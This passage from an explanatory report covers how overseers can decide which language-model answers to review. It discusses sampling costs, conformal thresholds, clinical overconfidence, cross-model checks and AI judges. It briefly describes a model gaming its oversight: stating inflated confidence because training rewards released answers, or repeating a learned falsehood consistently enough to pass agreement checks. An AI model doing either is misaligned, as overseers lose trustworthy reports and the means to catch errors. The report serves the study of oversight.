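For any of these signals, an overseer needs graded answers to set a threshold with a known risk. Without them, the overseer can still use agreement by reviewing whenever two samples differ, but won't know how many errors go unreviewed.

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI lists $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. If a question has 500 tokens and the model writes 3,000, including its reasoning, one run of Fable costs about 12 cents. Running 1,000 questions once costs $124, and running them ten times costs $1,240. Asking for a stated confidence adds perhaps 20 tokens per answer, or 80 cents per 1,000 answers. If a reviewer charges $5 per answer, reviewing 170 answers costs $850, which is less than the $1,116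 for nine extra samples per question. Two runs with stated confidence cost only about $125 more than single runs, and this combination usually outperformed either signal alone over eight runs.

Stopping early reduces the number of samples needed. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, stopped sampling once the leading answer was far enough ahead that more samples were unlikely to change the result. This cut the average from 20 samples to about 10. In Ding's data, a similar rule cut the average from 50 to about 20 without raising the majority vote's error rate.

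Sampling many answers can add little delay when the samples run at the same time. In one test on medical questions, drawing up to 20 samples raised the average response time from 42 to 47 seconds (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*).

### What the providers expose

Customers of the major providers can't use every signal in the table. Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw text, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese guide to Gemini's reasoning, describes a similar arrangement in which developers get only the final output unless they ask for summaries. Counting hedges in a summary measures the summary's wording, which may leave out hesitations in the original trace.

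Token probabilities are also scarce. OpenAI withholds them whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always reason, but developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the newer models had stopped returning token probabilities. The reply was that this is intended for all Gemini 3 models. The thread doesn't cover Gemini 4.

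With the strongest closed models, an overseer can mainly use stated confidence, agreement between sampled answers, and token counts. Long reasoning distorts answer probability, so not having it matters less than not having the entropy of the full reasoning trace, which only people who run open-weight models can compute.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on one batch of graded answers may not work on the next. *Conformal calibration* uses graded examples to give a statistical guarantee about new ones. In Mouzouni's version, the model answers each of $n$ graded questions several times, and a program ranks the different answers by their number of votes. The score $s_i$ of question $i$ is the rank of the right answer: 1 if it won the vote, 2 if it came second, and infinity if no sample contained it. To include the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the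 method finds the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If that score is $M$, the system returns the $M$ most common answers to each new question.

With 99 graded questions and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. Suppose the right answer came first on 84 questions, second on 9, and never appeared on 6. The 90th smallest score is 2, so the system returns its top two answers to each new question. The guarantee holds however biased the model is, but it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that swapping graded and new questions would not change the statistics. A new question's score, ranked with the 99 graded scores, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest graded score.

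If the right answer never appeared on 12 of the 99 questions, the 90th score would be infinite, and no list of the model's own answers could meet the target. Mouzouni had this problem with GPT-4.1. At a target of 90%, the list contained the right answer on 95.6% of GSM8K questions, but only 83.8% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 70.7% of HumanEval programming problems. On 26.8% of the programming problems, all 20 samples were wrong. Because Mouzouni limited the list to answers the model had given, the guarantee no longer applied. Other tables in the paper give about 98% for the same model on MMLU, probably because they leave out questions that no sample got right.

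The paper also proposes a single "reliability level" for each model and task, which is the number of graded questions on which the top answer was right, divided by $n+1$. In the example it is 84/100. This is essentially the accuracy of the majority vote. It helps an overseer choose a model but gives every answer the same score, so it can't show which ones to review. The estimate is also imprecise with the 50 to 100 spot checks Mouzouni suggests. With 50 checks of a model that is right 90% of the time, it will typically be off by about four points.

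An overseer who accepts some answers and reviews others needs a guarantee about the error rate among the accepted ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets the acceptance threshold using the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate given the errors in a graded sample. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the graded sample contains no errors, the minimum number of accepted answers needed to certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence is 29. If the true error rate were 10%, 29 correct answers in a row would occur only $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, of the time.

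Searching through many thresholds weakens this kind of assurance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that picks the loosest threshold meeting the target on the graded answers. With a target of 10%, offsetting one wrong answer takes nine right ones, so the measured risk rises and falls as the threshold loosens. The rule can then pick a threshold that passes only because of a lucky run of right answers. The researchers constructed a case in which the rule exceeds its target. Their alternative certifies a cautious threshold on separate graded data, then loosens it by a limited number of steps. On three question sets, it accepted more answers than the cautious threshold alone but gained little when the safety margin was small.

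Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over questions like the graded ones. It may fail after a model update or when users start asking different questions. The average can also stay within the limit while one group of questions has a high error rate, if another group's rate is low. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* reports that, with a single threshold, error rates for individual groups exceeded the limit in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions.

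### Confident errors in a clinical test

How much an error matters depends on what someone does with the answer. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the options that could lead to serious harm. They measured confidence by repeated sampling, where 1 means every sample chose the same option. They called an answer *dangerously overconfident* if it was wrong, clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80.

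| Information given to the models | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Without added information, about two thirds of the high-risk errors were consistent enough to pass the 0.80 threshold. The multi-step search was more accurate than the single search but also produced more dangerous overconfidence, which an overseer who tracked only accuracy would have missed. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote their explanations, so the last row shows the best that good evidence could do, and a search system is unlikely to match it.

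Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable safety signal. Without added information, confidence averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. That difference could help to rank answers, and a stricter threshold would let fewer errors through but would require more reviews. In eight models, voting over up to 20 samples lowered the rate of high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

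### What the signals show about honesty

Stated confidence is the most direct evidence of honesty because it is the only one of these signals in which the model reports its own doubt. But it is easy to shift. In Mei and colleagues' tests, just asking for flaws lowered o3-mini's confidence. Training incentives also affect it, as the calibration rewards showed. If a system releases only answers with a stated confidence above 90%, and its developers train the model to get more answers released, training would favor stating 95% whether or not that confidence is justified.

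Agreement between sampled answers is less exposed to this incentive because it doesn't depend on the model's reports about itself. But it measures only how stable the answers are, so a model that has absorbed a falsehood, or has learned to output one, can repeat it in every sample and pass the check.

An overseer can compare a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its sampled answers, without needing graded answers. This can expose a model that states high confidence in answers that contradict one another. But passing this test doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same falsehood with high confidence.

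### Checks that can expose a repeated error

A model tends to repeat its errors when given the same prompt, so an overseer can change the prompt, change the model or look for evidence elsewhere.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tried ten ways of altering a question, including paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. Each test compared the original answer with the answers to three altered versions. Overall, 60% of the wrong answers were consistent across versions, so the alterations exposed the other 40%. About 4% of all answers were both wrong and consistent after translation, compared with 5% to 6% after paraphrasing, so translation may be slightly better at exposing errors.

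The researchers also argue that these errors are stable because their number hardly changes as the threshold for consistency rises. But this mostly follows from their formula. For four answers, consistency is one minus the entropy divided by $\ln 4$. If three of the four agree, consistency is only 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects almost the same cases, those where all four agree. Yet the paper reports identical answers for only 77.7% of the consistent errors, which is puzzling. The finding that most errors persist after rewording doesn't depend on that figure.

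An overseer can test a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by shuffling the options, but many answers can fail this test. When Ding tried it on 48 GPQA questions, the majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of them for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. An overseer who accepted only answers that stayed the same would have to review most of GPT-4.1 mini's answers.

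Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on the same 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). The expected rate, based on how often each model chose each option, was 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed. Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the answer key, since all four models missed the same six questions and all chose the same option on one of them.

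A second model can still reveal many errors. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions in the audit, which suggests roughly 24 errors on these 46. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on 10, so the two models would disagree on about 14 of GPT-4.1's errors. But an overseer would have to review many answers, because GPT-4.1 and the Claude models agreed on only 48% to 63% of the questions.

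Zhang, Gondara and Novikova are more pessimistic, concluding that combining models does not detect consistent errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, against about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Part of this excess could come from hard questions, which make both models more likely to fail. The expected figure implies that each model was wrong on roughly 10% of the items, or about 440. If so, each was right on about a third of the other's errors, and comparing their answers would reveal at least those errors.

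Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same material. Wind and colleagues took a vote among Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. All three chose the same wrong option on 7% of the radiology questions, which accounted for nearly half of the vote's errors. When all three received the same retrieved text, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87%, but the share of questions with a unanimous error rose to 9%. That increase is only four questions, but it fits the idea that one misleading passage can lead every model that reads it to the same wrong answer.

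### When one AI grades another

Many companies use language models to judge other models' answers, often in panels. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested models on answering questions, not on grading answers. Its findings may also apply to judges, because a model is likely to approve a false answer that it would give itself. The paper cites more direct evidence from Krumdick and colleagues, who collected expert assessments of 1,200 responses to finance and business questions. Without a reference answer, AI judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. A panel could therefore be unanimous and wrong on the questions where an overseer most needs help.

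Mouzouni reports that about 65% of GPT-4.1's first attempts at HumanEval programming problems passed the tests when run. When GPT-4.1 judged the attempts without running the code, it approved 91.5%. Even if every program it rejected was faulty, it must have approved about three quarters of the faulty ones. Asking a judge more often may not help. On a set of movie recommendation questions, the judge approved 73.6% of answers with one verdict and 72.8% with a vote of ten.

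Running the code provides information that neither the model nor the judge had. A calculator, a database or the original document can do the same for other kinds of answers. These checks can also miss errors, since a program can pass its tests and still fail on an untested input.

### Long texts and agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer. Two good reports on the same subject may not share a single sentence, so a program can't count matching answers. An overseer can instead split a report into claims and check whether other samples support each one. Accepting or rejecting the whole report would be too crude. If a report makes 30 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%.

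Conformal methods can adapt to this by making claims less specific. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Mohri and Hashimoto in which a system does this until a claim meets the guarantee. For example, it might replace a person's exact date of birth with the year or the decade, so the reader gets a vaguer statement instead of no answer.

Grouping free-text answers by meaning is another weak point, because it can hide real disagreement. Mouzouni's results for open-ended questions do not test this well, because GPT-4.1 first sorted the answers into "correct" and "incorrect", and the vote then counted those labels. The reliability level of 96.8% on TruthfulQA therefore depends on how GPT-4.1 labelled each answer, and is little evidence of whether the answers agreed with each other.

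Repeated sampling is harder with agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, because each run can change something. An overseer can't make a bank transfer ten times to see whether the transfers agree. For some tasks, the agent can work in several isolated copies of the system, and a program can compare the final results. For others, the overseer can sample only the next action several times before any is carried out, and hold a payment if the recipient or amount differs between samples. But all those samples start from the same history, so an earlier mistake, such as reading the wrong invoice, could lead them all to propose the same wrong payment.

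Guarantees for agents are also harder to justify. Mouzouni refers to AI agents in the title but experiments only with single questions, leaving longer interactions to future work. In a long task, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so graded steps from earlier tasks may not be exchangeable with new ones. Treating each whole task as one example would avoid that problem, but someone would have to grade many complete tasks.
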